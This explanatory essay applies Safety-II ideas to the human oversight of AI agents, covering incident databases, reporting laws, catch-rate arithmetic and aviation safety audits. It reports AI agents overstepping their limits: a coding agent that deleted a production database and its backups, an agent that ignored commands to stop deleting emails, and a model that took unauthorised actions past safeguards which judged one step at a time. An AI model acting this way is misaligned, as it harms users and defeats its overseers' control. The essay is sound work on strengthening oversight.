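# Learning from what goes right in the human oversight of deployed AI

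## What human oversight of AI involves and what Safety-II proposes

Human oversight of AI is the work people do when they watch, check, approve, interrupt or correct an AI system in use. Most of it is uneventful. For example, a software engineer might spend an afternoon supervising a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on a computer with some independence. The agent asks permission before each command, and the engineer approves several dozen, such as listing files, running tests and installing a package. Then the agent proposes to delete a directory that looks like leftover test data. The engineer remembers that a colleague keeps the only copy of some customer records there, refuses, and tells the agent to leave the directory alone. The work continues, and nobody records the refusal because nothing went wrong.

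If the engineer had clicked "approve", the deletion might well have become an incident, meaning a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Incident databases collect such events. The deletion that the engineer stopped also came close to causing harm, but it left no record, and only the engineer knows the reason for stopping it (knowing where a colleague keeps files). The dozens of approvals leave even less behind. Safety-II is a school of safety science, developed largely around aviation and hospitals, whose proponents argue that organisations should study this ordinary, mostly successful work as well as their accidents. Whether it can help deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work or services, depends first on what their overseers do all day.

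### Forms of oversight

The engineer approves each action before it happens, an arrangement called a "human in the loop". This can be the strictest form of oversight. But Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that an approval step can hide a process that is really automated, where the person is there only to tick a box and the system was not designed to act on their judgement.

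A person can instead let the system run and step in when something looks wrong, which makes them a "human on the loop". Pilots have long worked this way with automatic flight guidance, which they may use only within set limits of altitude, speed and weather. The overseer has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm arrives. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for a person to do this. Manheim and Homewood think that code written by language models is often too hard to understand for this kind of oversight, because even the developers of a complex system frequently cannot tell what a change will do. In their view, tests or formal proofs can check the change, but a person watching in real time cannot do so in any meaningful way. They argue this from the nature of software, not from measurements, and the argument fits some of the engineer's decisions better than others. The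 engineer can read on the screen that a command deletes a directory, but it is much harder to see whether a rewritten function will corrupt invoices next month.

Review after the fact suits work that people can undo. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment in time can reverse it, and an applicant whom an automated system rejects can appeal to a human. Where the system produces more than anyone can reread, auditors check a sample of its logs or outputs. An audit only helps if the auditor can work out from the log what happened. Manheim and Homewood point out that a second reviewer can catch a first reviewer's slip, but further review doesn't help if the reviewers lack the understanding to recognise a given type of failure.

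They also suggest a rough measure for cases where a deployer has nothing better, which is to multiply three rates:

coverage × detection × remediation

Suppose reviewers check half of an agent's actions, notice 60% of the harmful ones among those they check, and correct 90% of the ones they notice. Oversight then corrects 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27, or 27%, of the harmful actions. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how nearly three quarters of harmful actions can go uncorrected even when all three rates are passable. The detection rate is hard to measure because calculating it requires knowing how many harmful actions the reviewers missed.

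Whatever form oversight takes, how well it works depends a good deal on the position of the person doing it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions under which an overseer can reliably reduce risk. The overseer needs causal power, meaning a way to change what the system does or what follows from it, such as a stop button that works. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to see that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it. They need self-control, which a person watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles may lose on a shift dull enough to make anyone's mind wander. And they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to prevent the harm. The engineer met all four conditions on the deletion, but the deciding factor was knowledge of a colleague's habits, which no job description would have listed.

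### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood object to how loosely laws and standards use the word "oversight". They reserve "control" for operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for work done after the fact, or at the level of management and policy, to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. A sandbox, which seals an agent off from files it should not reach, is a control, and so is the engineer's refusal. Log audits and rules that make a company liable for damage are forms of oversight.

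The distinction is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood allow for "active oversight", in which a person monitors a running system and triggers a control when necessary. They also show that the same arrangement can fall on either side. A manager can describe a factory line with a human quality inspector at the end as an automated line with an outside overseer who rejects bad products, or as a single system with a human in the loop, even though the inspector's job is the same. Manheim and Homewood want deployers to state clearly which method they use, what risk it addresses and how it is supposed to work, because merely claiming that a human is in the loop demonstrates very little.

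Most other writers use "human oversight" broadly enough to cover both control and oversight in the narrower sense. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when they judge it necessary, with the aim of reducing the risks of using the system for a specific task. The broad sense suits the study of routine work better. An engineer who refuses a command and later reads back through the logs has moved from control to oversight without noticing, and what they learned from one will affect how they do the other.

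### Who does the overseeing

Gaube and colleagues separate the task, which the AI system performs or assists with, from the oversight of that task, and divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people handle individual outputs as they appear. In systemic oversight, developers and others examine many cases together and change the system, the task or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

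Their worked example is a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist who reads the scan and sees that the tool is wrong overrides it for that patient. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a decline in the tool's performance over time. If a pattern emerges, a radiology governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it and report the problem to the vendor. One person can hold several of these roles. The radiologist who uses the tool also oversees it in real time, just as the engineer both works with the coding agent and supervises it.

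In every layer, the overseer repeats the same loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. The decision can be to do nothing, as it nearly always was during the engineer's afternoon. An override changes a report or halts a command, but an outside observer can't tell a considered decision to let something pass from a click made without reading.

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that neither of the two official overseers would take responsibility because they shared it. The template is therefore useful for planning, but it mostly describes how an organisation intends its oversight to work. Finding out how the two overseers divide the job on a busy day requires a different kind of inquiry.

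### Where Safety-II comes from

Resilience engineering, the research field behind Safety-II, studies how people and organisations cope with changing conditions. The field took its name in the early 2000s. David Woods, an American researcher on human work with automated systems, began to develop it between 2000 and 2003 as part of the response to several NASA accidents, according to Ohio State University's *Woods, David*. His chapter *How to Design a Safety Organization* uses one of them, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, as a test case for the new field. Investigators found that NASA had failed to balance safety risks against intense production pressure before that accident. The field's first symposium met in Sweden in 2004, and a book followed in 2006. Some historians of the field trace its ideas to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

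Erik Hollnagel, the other leading founder, coined the names Safety-I and Safety-II. He and his co-authors explained them to air traffic managers in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a 2013 white paper for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) wrote a version for healthcare with the same title, which remains the fullest short statement of the position.

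### Two definitions of safety

Safety-I is Hollnagel's name for managing safety by finding and removing the causes of failures. It defines safety as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. On the white paper's account, managers who work this way respond to an accident or a recognised risk, look for the cause, and then eliminate it or put a barrier in its way. They regard the people in the system mainly as a hazard, because people are its most variable part. (Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, denies in Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, that this resembles what safety engineers do.)

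Under Safety-II, safety is a system's ability to function as required under varying conditions, so that as many outcomes as possible are acceptable. Managing safety then means understanding how work usually succeeds and supporting whatever makes it succeed. In this view, the people in the system are a resource because they supply the flexibility that the design lacks.

Changing the definition of safety changes what investigators observe. If one operation in 10,000 fails, a Safety-I investigator studies that one case and ignores the other 9,999. Worse, as safety improves there are fewer failures to study, and a perfect record leaves nothing to measure. Failure rates vary widely between fields. EUROCONTROL counts 75 accidents in 37.5 million flights in 2012, or one in 500,000, while Hollnagel and colleagues put the failure rate for hospital patients at anywhere from a few percent to 10%, depending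 on how one counts. A deployer has no reason to assume that its AI system's failure rate is close to either.

### The same adaptations behind success and failure

Hollnagel and colleagues argue that good and bad outcomes both come from the everyday adjustments people make because no plan covers every situation. If work instead went right whenever people followed the procedure and wrong whenever they departed from it, managers could simply enforce the procedure, and success would not be worth studying just because it is more common.

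Such an adjustment is an adaptation, meaning a change people make to how they work to cope with conditions the plan did not cover. Some adaptations make up for missing time, materials or information. Others keep working conditions tolerable or avoid circumstances that people know to be harmful. Because people adapt when time and knowledge are short, their adaptations are approximate, but usually good enough.

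The white paper's examples come from clinical work, but its argument can also be applied to the engineer. After the twentieth harmless request, the engineer starts to skim commands that list files or run tests, and reads closely only those that delete, install or send something. This is a sensible use of limited attention, and it may be why the engineer was alert enough to catch the deletion. But the same habit would let a harmful command through if it looked like a routine test. An investigator who then wrote "engineer did not read the command" would be describing something the engineer had done successfully all week. Hollnagel and colleagues would have the investigator start with that week, asking how the work usually goes right and what was different this time.

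Work that ends badly sometimes differs very little from work that goes well. The white paper describes harmful outcomes that arise when several ordinary variations coincide, such as a nurse's headache on a day when two departments are quarrelling over resources. None of these variations is a fault that anyone could have repaired in advance. The white paper supports this account with examples and does not establish how often accidents happen this way. It also acknowledges that other adverse outcomes come from plain failures and malfunctions.

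### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

If adaptation is everywhere, a job will differ from its description on paper. Hollnagel and colleagues use "work-as-imagined" for the work as rules and designs describe it and as managers assume people do it. Work-as-done is what people actually do. The two differ partly because those who write the rules learn about front-line work late and at second or third hand.

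Practice also differs from written guidance because full compliance can be impossible. A guideline on headache or asthma may run to fifty pages or more, and an emergency department doctor who read and applied all of it for each such patient would have almost no time to treat anyone. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and according to the white paper, staff who tried to use them all continuously would bring the system to a halt.

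A deployer's policy might likewise state that an engineer reads and understands every command before approving it. This is work-as-imagined, and it could be accurate for only the first ten minutes of the afternoon. The gap between the policy and actual practice matters for safety because managers who believe the policy will count each approval as a check, and will plan their other safeguards around checks that may not be happening. The gap alone doesn't show whether the engineer is doing the job well or badly, so someone has to observe the work to find out.

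### Reliability as a "dynamic non-event"

Good oversight is hard to observe, for a reason the organisational theorist Karl Weick identified long before anyone spoke of Safety-II. In 1987 he described reliability as a "dynamic non-event". *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019), which compares resilience engineering with Weick's own tradition of research on high-reliability organisations, explains the phrase. The outcome is a non-event because no accident occurs, so nothing attracts attention. The process is dynamic because people keep making small compensating changes that hold problems in check for the moment.

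Hollnagel found the phrase clever but asked how anyone could count something that does not happen. He proposed calling safety a dynamic event instead, the event being that an activity succeeds. Haavik and colleagues regard this as little more than wordplay, though they think it shows what researchers in each tradition look at. The rewording has a practical use for someone studying AI oversight. The survival of the customer records is a non-event, but the refusal that saved them happened at a particular time, for a reason the engineer could have explained, and a colleague could have noted it down.

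### Routine work, and the place of Safety-I

Safety-II directs attention to normal daily work, so its advice is broader than celebrating the refusal and copying outstanding overseers. EUROCONTROL's white paper illustrates this with a bell curve of performance. Normal daily work fills the wide middle, which organisations generally ignore, between the accidents and disasters that safety managers study at one end and the exceptional performance that organisations gratefully accept at the other. Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, also describe Safety-II's subject as everyday work that usually goes well. Hollnagel and colleagues advise people to give frequency priority over severity when choosing what to study. They expect many small improvements to ordinary performance to be worth more than one large improvement to exceptional performance.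 A study of the engineer's afternoon would therefore focus on the dozens of approvals and include the refusal as one case among many.

Organisations that adopt Safety-II can still investigate failures. Hollnagel and colleagues call Safety-I and Safety-II "complementary" views and recommend that organisations combine them and keep many of their existing methods. They concede that most adverse events are simple enough, or can be treated as simple enough, for find-and-fix to work. They also advise people who study success to stay alert to possible failure and to avoid favouring the most optimistic reading of events. They argue that Safety-II is needed for the remaining events, which they believe are growing in number as work becomes more complex and interdependent. They give no figure for how many there are.

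## What records of AI failures can and cannot show

In April 2026 a coding agent carried out the kind of deletion that the engineer refused. It misread a routine task and erased the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes the incident in its public monitor under the title *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The monitor has no entries for the commands that engineers refused that week, and nobody knows how many they refused.

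Hollnagel and colleagues accept that finding and fixing causes works for most adverse events. How well this can work for AI depends on which failures get recorded and how much the records leave out.

### How an event gets into a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters a harm must pass through to appear in a public database. The harm has to happen and be detectable (detection), and someone has to recognise that an AI failure led to it (attribution). Someone has to make a record that survives (recording), and the record has to reach a person who reports it (disclosure and reporting). The database has to pick up the report (capture), and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

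PocketOS got through the filters because customers lost a service and the agent clearly played a part. The engineer's refusal does not pass the first filter, because no harm happened.

Near misses count as incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that draws mostly on news reports. Its editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, and a few near misses do get recorded. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists an agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. A December 2026 entry in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how bank staff and police in Taiwan recognised a scammer's photographs as AI-generated and kept an 81-year-old man from losing money. The first case involved a senior figure at a large company and the second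 a police intervention, both of which make news. The engineer's refusal was also a good catch, meaning a case in which a reviewer or safeguard stopped an AI error before it did harm, but it involved nothing newsworthy.

Losses compound across the six filters. If 80% of harms passed each filter, about 26% would reach the database, and if half passed each, fewer than 2% would. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Some harms are also more likely to get through than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply to an English-speaking user, or a fatal crash that a regulator investigates, to get through easily. Their example of a harm that does not get through is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist reports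 it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

### How the two main databases collect events

People submit reports to the AIID, and editors review them. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors seem to submit what they happen to read, though some run keyword searches or use translation tools to find cases in other languages. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what a small group of people reads.

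Atherton, who edits the AIID, warns readers against treating clusters of incidents in the database as measures of frequency. Between May and July 2026 the database gained 148 new incident numbers, ending at 1618. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election there and worked backwards through the local press to find what the international news had missed. The search preserved cases that would otherwise have stayed obscure, but it did not show that Kosovo has an unusual amount of AI harm.

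The OECD's monitor is far larger, with about 19,700 entries in early December 2026. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, but the category is loose. In early December it included a warning about AI from the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and a cryptocurrency exchange's announcement of a fund to improve encryption. Earlier in 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries, more than a third of them hazards.

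The monitor can also record the same event twice, because it processes news in rolling four-day windows and an article that appears a week after the first report can create a second entry. When a journalist describes a trend, the software sometimes files it as a single incident. The OECD cautions in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that the data may contain errors and omissions. Mengesha and colleagues still think under-reporting is so widespread that even a database that counts some events twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm.

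### Why a rising count is hard to read

Three things determine how many incidents a database records:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose that over a year people use an AI system three times as much, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists report twice as large a share of the harms. The number of reported harms triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3) even though each use is safer. An analyst who sees only that number can't distinguish this system from one that has become three times as dangerous.

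Records of failures don't show the total number of cases, good and bad, which an analyst needs to calculate a failure rate. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that users in the United States had 4 million conversations in which they sought support from a chatbot in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7 while the total tripled, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%.

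These estimates rest on little data. The researchers took OpenAI's figures for how many of its users have such conversations and how often its models respond badly, and applied them to every chatbot. Because they calculated harm by multiplying use by OpenAI's failure rates, the improvement they found is essentially the one OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had also measured those rates on challenging conversations, so the totals may well be too high. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, they estimated a 58.6% probability that use is rising while harm per use falls, and a 9.8% probability that harm per use is rising. They could not classify the rest.

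The exercise was still worth doing, because the incident databases alone suggested an alarming rise. Matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor. After the researchers removed duplicates and composites from the OECD entries, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. Because that share depends on the total amount of AI news, a boom in articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower it without making anyone safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage of incidents and hazards into 14 themes and tracks their relative shares, so a theme's share can fall simply because reporters covered another theme more.

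### What news reports leave out about causes

People might still learn from a database how to prevent failures, even if they can't learn from it how common the failures are. The AIID's founders had aviation in mind, where specialist teams investigate accidents and publish detailed findings. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 AIID incidents and their 4,743 reports, and accepted that the database falls short of that aim. News stories seldom have enough technical detail for a developer to avoid repeating the mistake. The editors have tried to fill the gap by recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

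Richards and colleagues also describe an exception, a 2022 study by Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Transport investigators had published reports on that crash, as they do for few other AI failures.

The most useful evidence about agent failures usually stays inside the company. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an agent incident into system factors (such as training data and standing instructions), contextual factors (such as the tools an agent can use) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). "Misread a routine task" describes a cognitive error. To explain it, an investigator would need the agent's activity logs, system documentation and details of its tools. The agent's chain of thought,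 the reasoning it writes out as it works, can also help. Public databases rarely have any of this, partly because it can be sensitive. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

If a human reviewer approved the harmful command, an investigator would also want to see the approval request as it appeared on screen and know how long the reviewer spent on it. Comparing this approval with the reviewer's others that day would help, since a two-second review means little if every approval took two seconds.

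### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting laws could eventually supply better records than the news does. The EU's AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop AI systems or market them under their own name, to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives them at most 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law.

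This reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union has postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The amendments that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Few providers are likely to file reports before then. The amendments also require providers to report serious incidents directly to the European Commission's AI Office if that office has sole authority over the high-risk system, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. A separate duty, already in force, covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The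 European Commission published a form for their reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

The California and New York laws apply only to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. California's law is in force and gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. Mengesha and colleagues note that both laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and that neither requires the reports to be public. The loss of one company's database would probably fall well below the threshold for reporting.

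According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a New York report must give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of a model. A regulator will learn from it that something went badly wrong, but none of these reporting duties requires a company to disclose how often its reviewers stopped a harmful action or how many actions they reviewed. The EU has separate rules on monitoring systems after their release.

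### What an incident file hides about skimming

A deployer can keep much better records of its own failures than any public database, and still misread them. Suppose a company's reviewers check 10,000 agent actions, of which 100 are harmful. They skim 80% of the actions and read the other 20% in full, and harmful actions are equally common in both groups. Reviewers catch half of the harmful actions they skim and 90% of those they read.

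| | Skimmed | Read in full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Caught | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Missed | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Missed harm per action reviewed | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.42% |

The company records every miss in an incident file, so the file contains 42 cases, 40 of which a reviewer had skimmed. The 58 catches are not in the file because nothing went wrong in those cases. A manager who reads it will probably conclude that skimming causes incidents and order everyone to read everything.

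In this company, skimming is worse than full reading, as the bottom row of the table shows. But the manager couldn't have known that from the file, where 95% of the misses followed a skim. If reviewers had also skimmed about 95% of all actions, we would expect that share of the misses even if skimming made no difference. If they had skimmed 99%, the same 42 cases would make full reading look more dangerous.

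| Share of all actions skimmed | Missed harm per skimmed action | Missed harm per fully read action |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| About 95% | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 99% | 0.40% | 2.00% |

Counting how many actions reviewers skimmed and how many they read would show which row applies. Most approval software could log a rough measure of this, such as the time between a request and the reviewer's click.

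Even that would not show how good the reviewers are. Suppose that the 8,000 skimmed actions had included 400 harmful ones instead of 80, and that reviewers caught 360 of them. The file would still contain 40 skimmed misses, and missed harm would still be 0.5% of skimmed actions. But reviewers would be catching 90% of harmful actions whether they skimmed or read. They would miss more among the skimmed actions only because more of those were harmful, and an order to read everything would take a great deal of time for no obvious gain. Only the number of skimmed catches, 40 or 360, would distinguish the two situations, and the company threw away its records of catches.

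Calculating the catch rate, the share of harmful actions or outputs that oversight stops, therefore requires both numbers. In the original example, the rate is 58 out of 100. The calculation also requires an accurate count of the misses. The example assumed that every miss came to light, but in practice a corrupted invoice may go unnoticed for months. An organisation can test how much reviewers overlook by planting known bad cases among the ordinary ones.

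### Separating bad outputs from failed oversight

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a formula that makes the gap easier to locate:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H]

P(F) is the probability that the AI system fails (F) on any one decision, for example by proposing a harmful command. P(H|F,A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm (H) when the level of automation is A, which ranges from 0 to 1. E[S|H] is the average severity (S) of the loss when harm occurs. The product of these three terms is the average loss per decision.

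The formula holds if harm comes only from failures, there is no loss without harm, and the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah also assume that every executed failure does harm, which makes the middle term the probability that a failed output gets executed. This assumption means the equation will sometimes overstate the harm, since a company can execute a mistaken deletion and restore the files from a backup an hour later.

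In the invented company, 100 of 10,000 actions were failures, so P(F) is 0.01. Of those 100 failures, 42 got past the reviewers, so the middle term is 0.42. If the average harm costs $1,000, the expected loss per action is 0.01 × 0.42 × $1,000 = $4.20.

Without a record of catches, the company would still know that 42 of 10,000 actions did harm. It could work out that the first two terms, the agent's failure rate and the share of failures reviewers miss, multiply to 0.0042, but it wouldn't know either one. The agent might fail on 0.42% of actions while reviewers catch nothing, or it might fail on 10% while reviewers stop all but 4.2% of the failures. The company is paying for a useless review process in the first case. In the second, the service depends on the reviewers, but a manager who saw only a short list of incidents might decide that the agent was reliable enough to need fewer of them.

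Srivastava and Sah's own case study has the same difficulty. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff halted it. Srivastava and Sah set the level of automation at about 0.9 and used that number as the probability that a failure causes harm. They then estimated the maximum exposure at $500 million and calculated that P(F) was about 0.98. A probability close to 1 is unsurprising because they chose an event in which the failure had already happened, and the 0.9 cannot be derived from the incident. They present the case as an illustration and leave estimation from real data to later work.

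They also believe that organisations spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight. They may be right, but this is a claim about the size of the formula's middle term, and they have no measurements of it. How much the formula can help a deployer depends on whether the deployer records what its reviewers stop.

### What a single failure can teach

Many useful lessons from a failure don't require knowing how often it happens. The PocketOS agent deleted the backups together with the database, so the backups were within its reach. Any company that gives an agent similar access can immediately move its own backups out of the agent's reach, without knowing how often such deletions happen. A single failure shows that something is possible, which is often all a deployer needs to know when the harm is severe and the fix is easy.

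Failures can also show that a company was testing for the wrong things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes giving some of the company's staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model kept going where earlier models had stopped, and it sometimes took actions that its users had not authorised or that broke explicit restrictions. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this behaviour. Some of its safeguards judged one action at a time, so they could miss problems that arose from a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

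OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and trained it to do better. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done, and added a monitor that examines a whole session and can pause the work and alert the user, who then decides whether to let the model continue. This is a strong example of find-and-fix, and studying ordinary successful sessions probably wouldn't have revealed the problem as quickly.

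OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. OpenAI also reports that doing better on evaluations based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use.

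OpenAI's account gives no catch rates, and replaying known failures mainly tests whether a company has fixed them. OpenAI acknowledges that the replays could not reproduce the original conditions exactly. A few quiet weeks are encouraging, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from them without the number of sessions.

The repair soon required information about sessions in which nothing was wrong. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been tuning them to interrupt people less often without weakening the protection. The failures that prompted the pause can't show which interruptions were unnecessary. To identify those, OpenAI needs to know about the sessions that the monitor stopped and a user then reviewed, found harmless and allowed to continue.

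## Observing oversight at work and mapping how it is done

Delta Air Lines lacked the same kind of information in 1994. It had written a new course on how cockpit crews should communicate and share their work, and its managers wanted to know whether pilots did any of this on ordinary flights. They had results from simulator sessions and check flights, but pilots on a check flight know someone is grading them. So the airline and researchers from the University of Texas put observers in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit. Within three months the observers had watched more than 450 scheduled flights.

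*Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) describes how this project grew into LOSA, which the UN's aviation agency later endorsed. Its developers have published the procedure and many of the results, so a deployer can see what it would take to watch its own reviewers at work. All the evidence for LOSA comes from aviation, and using it on people who supervise AI is a proposal.

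### How a Line Operations Safety Audit works

Most of the observers are working pilots from the airline. Management and the pilots' union each list candidates, and the people on both lists become observers. The US aviation regulator's guide, *Line Operations Safety Audits* (FAA, 2006), suggests that pilots with audit experience at other airlines should make up 10 to 20% of the team, because they notice hazards that the airline's own staff have stopped seeing. Observers train for several days and make one or two trial flights, then review their notes with trainers.

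On each flight the observer looks for three kinds of event. A threat is something outside the crew's influence that makes the flight harder and needs their attention, such as a thunderstorm or a late change of runway. An error is something the crew do, or fail to do, that departs from what they or the airline intended. An undesired aircraft state is an unsafe position, speed or configuration caused by the crew's actions, such as coming in to land too fast. For every error, the observer records who noticed it, if anyone, how the crew responded and what resulted. The observer also writes an account of the whole flight, and Klinect and colleagues report that writing it up commonly takes three to four hours.

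Analysts then check the codes against the written accounts, and a small group of the airline's own experts compares them with its manuals. If an observer logged an error for a missing callout (a phrase one pilot says aloud at a set point) but no manual requires that callout, the group deletes the error. The airline gets a report on how often each threat and error occurs and how well crews handle it, and a short list of things to improve.

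The rates can show whether a problem lies with the people or with the rule. If 5% of crews make the same callout error, the FAA suggests looking at those crews. If half of all crews make it, the procedure is probably at fault. A deployer could apply the same test to a policy that requires reviewers to read every command in full. If nearly every reviewer breaks it, the deployer should look at the policy first.

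### What observers found on normal flights

Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, pooled 4,532 flights from 25 audits between 2002 and 2006. Crews met an average of 4.2 threats per flight, and only 3% of flights had none. Crews managed about 90% of the threats, meaning those threats did not contribute to an error.

About 80% of flights had at least one crew error, and the average was three per flight. Crews missed or did not respond to roughly 45% of these errors. About 25% of all errors led to another error or to an undesired aircraft state, and a third of flights entered such a state.

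Crews missed or ignored 45% of errors, and 25% of errors had consequences, so at least a fifth of all errors got no response and led to nothing. In some of those cases the crew may have judged, correctly, that the error didn't matter, and in others they were lucky. Observers can also miss errors, so the true share that went unnoticed could be higher.

The audits also showed that crews routinely broke the rule to abandon an unstable approach, one in which the aircraft is outside the limits for a safe landing. About 5% of flights had an unstable approach, and crews abandoned only 5% of those, or about 11 of some 227 in a sample of this size. Merritt and Klinect suggest that crews may have wanted to save time and fuel, or may have shown poor airmanship or bravado, but the observations can't show which.

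Airlines can repeat an audit to see whether a change worked. Continental Airlines trained all its pilots in managing errors after its 1996 audit. When it repeated the audit in 2000, it found 70% fewer approaches outside its criteria, according to its own manager of human factors training. Continental had made several changes at once and had no comparison group, so the training may account for only part of the drop.

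One finding from aviation counts against the idea that people's shortcuts mostly help. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that, in the LOSA archive, crews made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on flights where they never knowingly broke a procedure and 3.9 on flights where they knowingly broke one. Both groups of flights had about the same number of threats. Careless crews might both take more shortcuts and make more errors, so the difference doesn't prove that shortcuts cause errors. Still, observers have good reason to record what happened after a shortcut rather than assume it helped.

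### NASA's studies of what pilots and controllers do well

The LOSA form organises the record of a flight around problems. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) point out that pilots and controllers often act before a threat appears. LOSA records what crews did well mainly in written accounts, which are hard to analyse. Holbrook's team at NASA looked for ways to collect this missing information.

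A rough calculation helped motivate NASA's work. *Learning from what goes well* (Barshi, 2023) starts with 244 million jet departures and 388 accidents over ten years. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, it contributed to about 310 of them. If pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of the other flights, they did so about 48.8 million times. *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* (Holbrook, 2024) puts the ratio at more than 157,000 interventions that keep a flight safe for each accident that pilot error contributes to.

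That ratio overstates what pilots do if it is read as a count of accidents prevented, because many malfunctions are minor. Nobody has measured how many would have caused an accident without the crew, but if it were one in 10,000, the ratio would fall to about 16 to 1.

For the 2019 study, Holbrook's team interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and 12 air traffic controllers with an average of 33 years' experience. The researchers asked each person to describe a specific unplanned or unexpected event during routine work, then asked what they had expected, noticed, done and learned. The team coded the pilots' transcripts line by line and drew maps linking each action to its goals, pressures and resources.

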